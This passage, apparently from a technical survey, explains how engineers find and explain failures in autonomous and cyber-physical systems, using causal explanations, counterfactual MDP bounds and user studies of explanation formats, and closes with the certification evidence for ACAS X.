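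It can also be unclear whether two failures are of the same type. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which deals with tests that fail in some runs and pass in others, warns that the answer depends on how engineers represent and cluster failures in each application, and that wrong groupings can distort later results.

### Unrealistic disturbances and untested ones

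A simulator can produce failures that could not happen in practice or that are not caused by a fault in the controller. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learn readable rules to identify such failures. One of the systems they tested was an autopilot that has to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. They found that the autopilot fails if the nose points steeply down and the throttle stays almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to its handbook, the aircraft cannot climb under those conditions, so the failure does not reveal a fault in the autopilot.

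Across the test systems, the rules caught 88% of failures on average, but 28% of the tests they predicted would fail actually passed. An expert has to check each rule before dismissing the failures it covers, because some of those failures may be genuine.

The model can also make a realistic failure look too rare. In the left-turn experiment, the oncoming car's disturbances were independent from one step to the next, so two hard accelerations in a row had a probability of one in a million. But a driver who has accelerated hard for 0.18 seconds will often continue. If the chance of continuing were 50%, the probability would be one in 2,000, or 500 times as high. With that change, a search for the most likely failure could return a different failure.

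Expert judgement about what is realistic can also be wrong. In the ACAS X stress test, Lee and colleagues considered it very rare for pilots to initially fly against an advisory. Yet real pilots have done the opposite of what TCAS told them, for example when they misunderstood the "Adjust vertical speed" advisory.

Every pilot in the simulator eventually complied with the advisories, so the same test could not have found an accident like the one over Überlingen, where a crew flew against its advisory on the controller's orders. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the test also could not find failures caused by measurement errors. Even among the disturbances it did control, the search was not exhaustive. It found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, but Lee and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one.

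## Explaining a single failure by its causes

Once a search for rare failures has recorded one, an engineer can look for its cause by changing part of the recorded situation and checking whether the failure still happens. The simplest version of this is the but-for test, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

This test fails when there is a backup cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If either match alone is enough to start the fire, removing just one would not have prevented it, so neither match passes the test. Actual causality, a theory of what caused one particular event, handles such cases by changing several things at once. Removing both matches prevents the fire, so each match is part of the cause.

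### Which obstacles caused a crash

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track. In one run, the car hits obstacle 6. They simulate the run again with some of the obstacles removed:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
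|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, provided no smaller selection from the set would do so. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form one such set, and obstacles 1, 5 and 6 form another. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash, provided removing only part of the set would not. Obstacles 1 and 3 form one such set. Obstacle 6 alone is another, but it is uninformative because removing the obstacle the car hit trivially prevents that crash.

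Engineers can generate more examples of the failure by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and varying the rest of the scene. To learn what would have prevented the failure, they need the necessary explanation.

Obstacle 5 appears in both sufficient explanations. If there were no others, removing obstacle 5 alone would also prevent the crash, because any remaining set of obstacles that caused it would contain another sufficient explanation. An engineer who has found only some of the sufficient explanations has to simulate the removal to find out whether it prevents the crash.

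A "sufficient" set of obstacles causes the crash on an otherwise empty track, but it may not do so when other obstacles are present. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Yet removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 from the full scene would have prevented the crash, even with 7, 8 and 9 in place. Each obstacle changes the car's path, so adding or removing one can prevent a crash.

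The method counts a collision with a different obstacle as a different outcome, so it can treat a crash as prevented even if the car avoids obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 8 instead. Elimelech and colleagues show why engineers have to define what counts as the same failure. In one of their scenes, removing an obstacle makes the car crash in a different place, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. But requiring the car to follow exactly the same path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the path slightly.

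### Searching by responsibility

With 15 obstacles there are 32,768 possible sets, and each test takes a simulation. The search therefore starts with the obstacles that seem to matter most. The responsibility of an obstacle is

$$\frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it}}$$

or 0 if no necessary explanation contains it. In the crash into obstacle 6, obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. Calculating these values exactly would be as hard as the original problem, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate them:

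1. Run the failing scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that engineers could move.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles and simulate each result. The main tests use 50 such trials.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, but discard any group that contains a smaller successful one.
4. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest remaining group that contains it.
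5. Starting from the original scene, remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes.
6. Look for a smaller selection of the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

A poor estimate slows the search but does not invalidate the result, because the last two steps check it by simulation. The search is guaranteed to find an explanation if removing all the movable obstacles prevents the crash. In the tests, however, the obstacle that the car had hit stayed in place, to rule out the uninformative answer of removing it. If the car would have hit that obstacle even on an otherwise empty track, the guarantee no longer applies, and the search could miss a solution that removes only some of the other obstacles.

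The tests used two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. The table compares the number of simulations used by the guided search with the number used by a search that tries all sets in order of size. The guided search's figures include its 50 random trials.

| Track | Obstacles | All sets in order of size | Guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long and wide, with lane shifts | 15 | 161 | 52 |
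| LiteRacer, short and narrow, with straight and curved segments | 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 |
| MetaDrive, curved road | 19 | 340 | 324 |

Guidance reduced the average in every setting, but sometimes by very little. In simple scenes, a guided search can need more runs than a full search. When Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations among six obstacles, the guided search needed a median of 137 runs and the full search needed 64. With 15 obstacles and 200 random trials, the guided search needed 399 runs, compared with 1,152 without guidance.

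### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Responsibility often fails to separate the candidates. In the crash caused by obstacles 7, 8 and 9, five obstacles have a responsibility of 1, because removing any one of them prevents the crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore let obstacles move, and replace the score with

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. Obstacle 8 now scores 0.90, which corresponds to a distance of only 0.11, while obstacle 0 scores 0.36, a distance of about 1.8. The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation get the three highest scores. This score usually made the search for sufficient explanations faster, and it is easier to interpret, since "a slightly wider gap would have been enough" is more useful advice than "the obstacle should not have existed".

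Yaacov and colleagues also used necessary explanations to look for the smallest change to a scene that avoids the crash. They devoted a third of the simulations to finding necessary explanations and the rest to moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this method with random changes and with DeCaF, a debugging tool introduced in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026). DeCaF learns a model of which inputs lead to failure and uses it to search for a similar input that passes.

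In LiteRacer, both their method and random changes always avoided the crash, while DeCaF sometimes did not. MetaDrive was harder. On a straight road with 19 obstacles and only 100 simulations per case, their method succeeded in 14 of 20 cases, random changes in 6 and DeCaF in 5. With 400 simulations, their method also found smaller changes in nearly every setting and was faster than DeCaF. On the LiteRacer track with lane shifts and 15 obstacles, its average change was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for DeCaF and 0.39 for random changes. DeCaF is also meant to infer general conditions under which the system behaves correctly, which the comparison does not cover.

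### Sharing responsibility along a run

The original score depends only on the smallest explanation, so an obstacle that appears in a single group of three scores higher than one that appears in hundreds of groups of four. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) criticise this property in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* and instead use Shapley values, which account for all the groups.

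One method assigns responsibility to the states of a failing run rather than to objects in the scene. It holds the system to its recorded choices except in selected states, where the system may choose again. A state is responsible if letting the system choose again there can make the difference between failure and success.

In one example, the system passes through states 0, 2 and 4 and then fails. At state 4, every available choice leads to failure, so choosing differently there would not have helped. At state 2, another choice would have avoided the failure. The last decision before an accident may therefore have no responsibility for it. To establish this, engineers need a model that lists the possible transitions from every state, whereas the obstacle method needs only a simulator.

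### What the obstacle method holds fixed

The obstacle method changes the scene but not the controller, so it can show that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered, but not whether the neural network misjudged a distance, turned too late or had no safe path left. The track's shape also stays fixed, so the method cannot identify a sharp bend as a cause.

Elimelech and colleagues exclude obstacles that the car never observed, such as those beyond the point of the crash. But their method does not represent the order of events involving the remaining obstacles, and that order can matter. In a well-known example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, but to establish this we need to know whose rock hit the bottle, not just who threw one.

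The obstacle model has no such intermediate events, so it gives obstacles 1 and 3 equal responsibility, even if the car swerved because of obstacle 3 and obstacle 1 would have mattered only if obstacle 3 had been absent. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a model that included the order of events would be more accurate, but say that it would make explanations much harder to compute.

### Replaying a failure with a different action

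The obstacle method also assumes that the same scene always produces the same run. In reality, gusts of wind, sensor errors and other people's decisions affect the outcome, and the record usually leaves some of them out. If a drone flew straight on and crashed, an investigator may want to know whether turning would have saved it under the same conditions. An MDP can help to answer this in three steps:

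1. Use the recorded action and outcome to infer which hidden chance events could have occurred.
2. Keep those chance events and replace the action.
3. Calculate the probability of each outcome.

After a crash, the estimated risk of an alternative action can differ from the forecast made before the flight. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of crashing if it flies straight and a 30% chance if it turns. If it flies straight and crashes, the investigator learns that conditions were bad enough to bring down a drone flying straight, and can revise the 30% estimate for turning.

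Whether those conditions would also have brought down a turning drone depends on facts that the MDP does not contain. Imagine ten equally likely gusts and two causal models, which specify what each gust would do after each action:

| Gusts | Flying straight | Turning, model A | Turning, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Crash | Crash | Safe |
| 4–5 | Crash | Safe | Safe |
| 6–8 | Safe | Safe | Crash |
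| 9–10 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In both models, flying straight crashes in five of ten cases and turning crashes in three, so both fit the same MDP. The recorded crash shows that the gust was one of the first five. Turning would have crashed in three of those five cases (60%) under model A and in none of them under model B. If the gusts go unrecorded, more flight data cannot show which model is right, because each flight shows what happens after only one of the two actions.

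### Bounds that cover every causal model

Investigators can instead calculate the range of answers that all the compatible models allow. If *p* is the probability of the recorded crash and *q* the probability of a crash after the other action, the probability that the other action would also have led to a crash lies between

$$\max\left(0,\frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

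With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the range is 0 to 60%, so the probability that turning would have saved the drone is at least 40%.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) narrows such ranges with two assumptions. Counterfactual stability means that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome relatively more likely. For example, if turning had a 70% probability of a crash, stability would imply that turning could not have saved this drone. Counterfactual monotonicity means that seeing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely under another action. It rules out model B, where the probability of a crash after turning falls from 30% to 0% once we know that the drone crashed.

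The researchers had worked out the bounds for exactly known MDPs in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The new paper extends them to interval MDPs, which give a range for each probability. For the drone, the different approaches give these results:

| What the investigator assumes | Probability that turning would also have crashed |
|---|---|
| Any causal model that fits the MDP | 0 to 60% |
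| The same, plus stability and monotonicity | 30 to 60% |
| The same, with crash probabilities known only to within 0.05 | 25 to 78% |

Monotonicity can be wrong in the cases that matter for collision avoidance. Suppose an aircraft descends and hits an intruder. The collision makes it more likely that the intruder was also descending, so a climb would probably have been safer than usual. If the MDP has a single "collision" state, monotonicity excludes this conclusion.

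The two assumptions narrow the range only if both actions can lead to some of the same next states. If the states include the drone's position, and turning always leads to a different position from flying straight, the range is again 0 to 60%. The answer therefore depends partly on how much detail the engineers put into the states, and an explanation should include this caveat.

Many earlier methods produce a single figure instead of a range by choosing one causal model, usually the Gumbel-max model, which uses a particular formula for how chance selects an outcome. For the drone, that model gives exactly 60%. The extra precision comes from the choice of formula, not from the record.

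### The fewest changes that would have helped

A failing run usually contains many decisions, so Lally and colleagues look for the smallest number of changed actions that would have been enough. They calculate the range for every possible transition at every step of the recorded run. Then they work backwards from the end, as in the calculation of the ACAS X table, but with a limit *k* on the number of recorded actions that may still change:

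$$V(s,t,k) = \max_a \min_{\tilde p}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s')\,V\big(s',t+1,k-\mathbf{1}[a \ne a_t]\big)\Big]$$

*R* is the reward, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the recorded action at time *t*, and the minimum is over all probabilities within the ranges. When *k* is 0, only the recorded action is permitted. The answer is the smallest *k* for which the worst-case expected reward reaches a chosen target. If the reward is 1 for ending the run safely and 0 otherwise, a target of 0.9 means that the changes would have made a safe ending at least 90% likely.

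In one test, a robot crosses a four-by-four grid and should reach the opposite corner without entering a fire in the middle. In the recorded run, it entered the fire. When the method can change only one action, it changes the second so that the robot moves back towards the start. Most of the simulated replays then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. When the method can change two actions, it instead changes the one that led into the fire, and more than 60% of the replays reach the goal. Which decision counts as the cause of the failure therefore depends on which better outcome the investigator has in mind.

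Lally and colleagues estimated the MDPs from 100,000 simulated runs, with ranges that all hold at once with at least 90% confidence. They then compared their method with the Gumbel-max approach on worst-case average reward (higher is better) across all the causal models that satisfy their assumptions. Both methods could change all but one of the recorded actions.

| Task | Bounds from the exact MDP | Bounds from estimated MDP | Gumbel-max from estimated MDP |
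|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with fire, 90% reliable moves | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The Gumbel-max approach often found too few changes, so an investigator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that one different decision would have been enough. But the comparison favours the bounds, because they are designed to do well in the worst case, which is what the test measures.

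More data narrows the ranges only up to a point. On the grid, Lally and colleagues calculated bounds on the reward that the best policy would have earned in each recorded run. With 10,000 simulated runs to estimate the MDP, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million runs, they averaged 241 and 389, almost the same as the 249 and 387 from the exact MDP. Most of the remaining width comes from uncertainty about the causal model, which further runs of the same kind cannot remove.

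The method needs a finite list of fully observed states and a specification of which transitions are possible. Lally and colleagues leave to future work unrecorded factors that influence both the action and the outcome. For example, if an operator took over because she heard an alarm that is missing from the log, the method could misjudge the effect of her action. The method also infers the chance events separately at each step, so a steady crosswind would have to be included in the state.

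If the failure happened in a simulator, as in the ACAS X stress test, engineers can replay the same disturbances because they know the random seeds. However, the simulator should draw each kind of disturbance from its own sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, a different action could change the order in which the simulator uses the numbers and produce a different gust.

### States that make failure more likely

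A probability-raising cause is a set of states that make failure more likely when the system reaches them. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, use a strict definition. For each state *c* in the set, and every policy that can reach *c* without first passing through another state in the set,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{reaches } c \text{ first}) > P(\text{failure})$$

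The set must also contain no state that the system can reach only through the others. In one small MDP, two states meet this definition. The probability of failure is at least 0.6 after one and 1 after the other. From the start, it is at most 0.48 under any policy. A second measure, recall, is the share of failing runs that pass through the set, so a cause with low recall leaves most failures unexplained.

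Which states count as causes of a failure can depend on probabilities that engineers know only roughly. Oura and Ito tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a ten-by-ten grid with two danger points. The robot's chance of entering a forbidden cell is between 45% and 60% at one point and between 50% and 70% at the other. Which states raise the probability of failure depends on which point is more dangerous.

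Using the average values, 52.5% and 60%, gives only the causes that apply when the second point is worse. If all values within the two ranges are equally likely, the first point is worse in about one case in six. Oura and Ito sampled 100 sets of probabilities, found the causes for each, and combined them into a short list that covered both possibilities. For each cause on the list, they also calculated a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that it is really a cause. The bound accounts for uncertainty about the probabilities, but not about whether the MDP has the right states.

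Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, incorporate actual causality by comparing runs that share the same background conditions. In their example, a car that has to climb out of a valley has an even chance of entering a certain state, defined by its position, speed and acceleration. The probability that it enters this state and then fails is 0.345, and the probability that it fails without entering it is 0.15. The car therefore fails 69% of the time after entering the state and 30% of the time otherwise. These percentages are a fairer comparison than the two probabilities, which also depend on how often the car enters the state.

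Their method requires a Markov chain of the whole system, including the controller. In their tests on three control tasks, including a simulated F-16 autopilot, grouping similar states improved efficiency by up to 95%.

### What each method allows an investigator to say

| Method | What it needs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | A simulator that repeats the run, and a definition of "the same failure" | "On an otherwise empty track, these three obstacles make this car crash in the same way." |
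| Necessary explanation | The same | "Without these two obstacles, this crash would not have happened." |
| Counterfactual MDP | A record of states and actions, an MDP, and causal assumptions | "Turning would have prevented this crash with a probability of 40 to 70%." |
| Probability-raising cause | An MDP, but no record of a failure | "Reaching this state makes a crash more likely." |

A cause that raises the probability of failure may not explain a particular failure. Suppose a drone crashes 15% of the time when it flies low and 10% of the time when it flies high. If it crashes while flying low, the bounds for counterfactuals put the probability that it would also have crashed at high altitude between 0 and 67%. From these figures alone, we can conclude only that flying high would have prevented this crash with a probability of at least one third, not that flying low caused it.

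## Testing explanations on the people who must use them

An explanation can be faithful to the controller and still be no use to the person who receives it. Researchers can test this by measuring four outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Stop a recording before the system acts, and ask what it will do |
| Spotting errors | Include cases where the system is wrong, and count how often people notice |
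| Acting correctly in time | Give people the controls and a realistic deadline, and record what they do and when |
| Reported trust | Ask people to rate statements such as "I trust this system" |

Trust is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire. The small user tests of SILVER and ReShap also measured how well people could predict actions, but only those of the readable copy.

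### Why trust ratings are not enough

Suppose a system's advice is right in 85 of 100 cases. Operator A always follows it and is right 85 times. Operator B follows 80 of the 85 correct recommendations and overrides 10 of the 15 wrong ones. If B acts correctly whenever she overrides wrong advice, she is right 90 times. Operator A may well report more trust in the system, even though B uses it better.

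Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts both, along with how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments of this kind and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. Some people trust a system without checking it, while others distrust it but have to use it anyway.

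Even following correct advice proves little if the person would have done the same without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore first decided on their own, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This design is hard to use for emergencies because people don't have time to decide twice.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) measured both how well 231 people predicted a simulated self-driving car's behavior and what they thought of the explanations they were given. Participants watched four short clips of the car and predicted its next moves, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was always the same three-layer decision tree, but different people saw it as a diagram, plain text, simplified text or program code.

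People who saw the diagram answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those who saw the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text more useful, and trust did not differ significantly between the formats. A developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the format that made people worse at predicting what the car would do. The diagram's advantage was smaller for people with little computer science experience, so the choice of format should also depend on the audience.

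Before the test, some participants watched the car crash and others watched it finish safely, although the car followed the same policy in both cases. Those who saw the crash viewed the system less favourably, but they predicted its actions about as well as the others did.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, computes answers for agents that choose actions by explicit rules over beliefs and goals. The method represents the agent's options as a tree of goals. Some goals require every step below them, while others require only one of several alternatives. A full explanation of an action contains three kinds of reason:

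- **Desires:** the goals that the action serves.
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made the action possible, and the unmet conditions that ruled out alternatives.
- **Valuings:** preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

For example, an agent can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, get better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or buy good coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six reasons: the agent wants kitchen coffee, it has its own card, a staff card is available, Ann is out, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

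If the user asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the method finds the lowest goal in the tree that both options serve, which is getting a staff card. It removes the reasons for pursuing that goal, since they apply equally to both options. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because it assumes the user did not find those actions surprising. The remaining reasons are that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

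How much shorter the answer becomes depends on where in the tree the options separate. By the same rules, the answer to "why fetch your card instead of going to the shop?" would keep all six reasons, because kitchen and shop separate at the top. If the user names no alternative, the method keeps every reason relevant to at least one possible alternative.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation barely changed as the full one grew longer.

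### Do people prefer the shorter answer?

Winikoff then ran an online survey with 161 respondents. He excluded 30 who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent trust ratings, which left 104. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, in three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. They rated their trust and judged whether the system had acted correctly. Those who saw explanations also rated the explanations' quality and level of detail, and how well they understood the system. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for each scenario.

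| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Median trust, out of 5 | 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot; 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone |
| Belief that they understood the system | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |

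The result for understanding is weak because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result 26% of the time even if the explanations made no difference.

Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than those who saw the full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence. Another possible reason is that the full explanations in two of the drone scenarios mention guiding a rescuer, although the drone was delivering supplies.

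Contrastive answers can also address the wrong question. In one scenario, a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station instead. The contrastive answer is that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. Most people would probably want to know why it was not guiding the rescuer. Its battery was low, but only the full explanation mentions this. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

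The systems acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so higher trust was appropriate. But the survey does not show whether contrastive explanations would increase trust in a system that was making a mistake. The ratings also partly reflected participants' trust in technology in general, which correlated with trust in the robot at 0.52 and trust in the drone at 0.38.

### When the advice is wrong

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested explanations of advice that was sometimes wrong. Their 105 participants played a game in which a chef has to deliver several meals on time. One group had no help. The others received one of three kinds of advice:

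- an action alone, such as "Chop the tomato"
- the action and everything it could contribute to, such as "for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal"
- the action and its immediate purpose, or subgoal, such as "for the salad meal"

For half of the people who received advice, about 15% of it was wrong. The wrong advice was plausible because it was a useful step towards a different meal. The researchers had warned participants about this and asked them to look out for it.

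People followed correct recommendations about equally often with all three kinds of advice. In one of the two games with advice, people who saw subgoals avoided significantly more of the wrong recommendations than the other groups. The subgoal probably helped because it was easy to check. If the pasta is due first, people can see that "chop the tomato for the salad" is a mistake, while "chop the tomato" could be right.

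The researchers then turned the advice off for a final game. People who had seen advice with subgoals, even if some of it was wrong, delivered their meals with less delay than those who had received unexplained and partly wrong advice. But Das and colleagues report that those who had seen subgoals had no significant advantage over people who had played without advice from the start.

Each group had only 15 people, all new to the game. Game time apparently advanced with each action, not with the clock, so participants could take as long as they liked to check the advice.

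Other research also suggests that ease of checking matters. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, making people think before they accepted advice helped, as did giving them a second opinion. Showing similar examples, important features or the system's uncertainty had no clear effect. Adding Shapley values or a risk estimate to a display may therefore not help an operator notice a mistake.

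### Predicting a self-driving car's mistakes

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, tested explanations in a real car. The study started with a neural network that scores 146 possible paths and chooses the one most like human driving. Its method, CW-Net, replaces the network's final layer with two parts. The first estimates the probability of each of eight or ten concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the second scores the paths using only those probabilities. A screen shows the probabilities to the driver.

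In simulation, the modified network drove about as well as the original. Because the concepts determine the score, they faithfully explain the network's decisions. But average precision was 23%, so most of the concepts the network detected on the road were not there. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can help reveal why a car behaves badly.

Three surprising events occurred on a private test track:

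- **The car kept stopping near a pick-up zone.** The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, it drove on. This test used a version of CW-Net in which the concepts did not affect the choice of path, so the explanation was not guaranteed to be faithful.
- **The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone.** The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.
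- **The car always stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%.** The driver noticed this and began to start the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the network received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A backup braking system had stopped the car.

In the last case, someone who only watched the car would have had good reason to trust it more after every stop.

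The researchers showed recordings of these events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public, with no comparison group. After seeing the concepts, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 understood the causes better, meaning that they chose the right cause or became more confident in it.

A larger online study had a comparison group. It used 12 clips from public roads in Las Vegas, half of them showing surprising behaviour. Of the 99 participants in the analysis, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, the screen went blank and participants answered six yes-or-no questions. The table shows how much better the group with concepts did, in standard deviations.

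| Question | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

A difference of 0.61 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would do better than one who did not about two-thirds of the time. The difference was larger for questions about what the system was taking in, but that result is less impressive because the screen nearly showed the answer.

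Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in unsurprising situations. But the 95% confidence interval for the −0.51 figure is roughly −0.9 to −0.1 before correction for multiple tests, so the concepts may have made ordinary driving harder to understand. A human was driving in all the Las Vegas clips, and the researchers had picked moments when the driving resembled the network's behaviour on the track. The study therefore did not test predictions of what the network itself did on public roads.

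### When there are only seconds to act

MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. None of the studies described above measured whether explanations help people act correctly before a real deadline. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, according to the researchers' project page, as reported in The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

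Even a short written explanation can take too long to read. One of Winikoff's full explanations for the drone has 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at four words a second. The contrastive version has 30 words and takes about 7.5 seconds. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot responds to a first advisory within five seconds. A decision tree with dozens of nodes would take far longer than that to work through.

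Time pressure also makes people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology cases with AI advice. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). More experienced participants relied on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026) reports a similar effect in people working with AI tools, who delegated more and changed the output less when time was short. Neither result alone shows that people accepted more wrong advice, but they had less time to check it.

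Whether operators should check the advice depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that operators who check catch half the mistakes but also reject 5% of the correct recommendations. If 15% of the advice is wrong, checking raises the share of correct actions from 85% to about 88%. If only 1% is wrong, checking lowers it from 99% to about 95%. With these numbers, checking helps only if more than about 9% of the advice is wrong. For a very reliable collision avoidance system, it is probably better to train pilots to follow the advisory at once and give them the explanation later.

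### What to explain before, during and after

**Beforehand**, operators have time to study a decision tree, practise predicting the system and learn where it fails. A pilot can learn that TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, and the CW-Net driver could have learned before the first test that the network received no data about cyclists. The evidence is strongest for this stage. Tambwekar and Gombolay showed that a tree helps people predict a car's actions when they have time to read it, and Das and colleagues found some benefit after the advice had stopped. But both studies tested people within a single session, so they do not show whether people would remember the explanations months later in an emergency.

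**During the event**, the operator needs an instruction and perhaps one fact that is easy to check, such as "Descend, traffic above". The wording of the instruction matters, because pilots have misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed". The evidence for adding a reason is indirect. Short subgoals helped players notice mistakes in the restaurant game, but those players were not in a hurry.

**Afterwards**, there is time for full explanations, contrastive questions and experiments. Winikoff cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues, where contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. Engineers can also test an explanation by changing the situation, as the CW-Net researchers did when they removed the traffic cone.

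## Using explanations in certification and accident investigation

Certifiers judge a system before it enters service, while investigators do so after something has gone wrong. A readable model can help a certifier find errors and choose tests. For example, the small decision tree for a car's cruise control exposed a mistake in the environment model. Readable rules also make it easier to prove that a controller never takes a given action.

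An explanation cannot show how often a system will fail in service, because the failure rate also depends on traffic, weather, sensors and people. It cannot replace accident records either, because investigators need them to check whether the explanation is true.

### How ACAS X gained acceptance

Regulators accepted ACAS X even though its logic is a table of costs that nobody can read in full. According to Katz and colleagues, most of the evidence concerned how the system performed.

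The first step was simulation, for which engineers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft meet. One Bayesian network generates the starting situation, and another generates what each aircraft does from moment to moment. Aircraft under air traffic control have a separate model because a controller's instructions make their flight paths depend on each other.

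The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a set of encounters produces 80 near mid-air collisions without the system and 10 with it, the risk ratio is 0.125. The engineers also counted unnecessary alerts, reversed advisories and advisories that made aircraft cross in altitude, because pilots would lose trust in the system if there were too many of these.

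The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight-test campaigns to check and update the simulator, hear what pilots thought of the alerts, and find performance problems. This was far too few encounters to establish that the system was safe, because even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1%. The crews also had to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart throughout. Pilots then made unscripted flights with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking of other aircraft.

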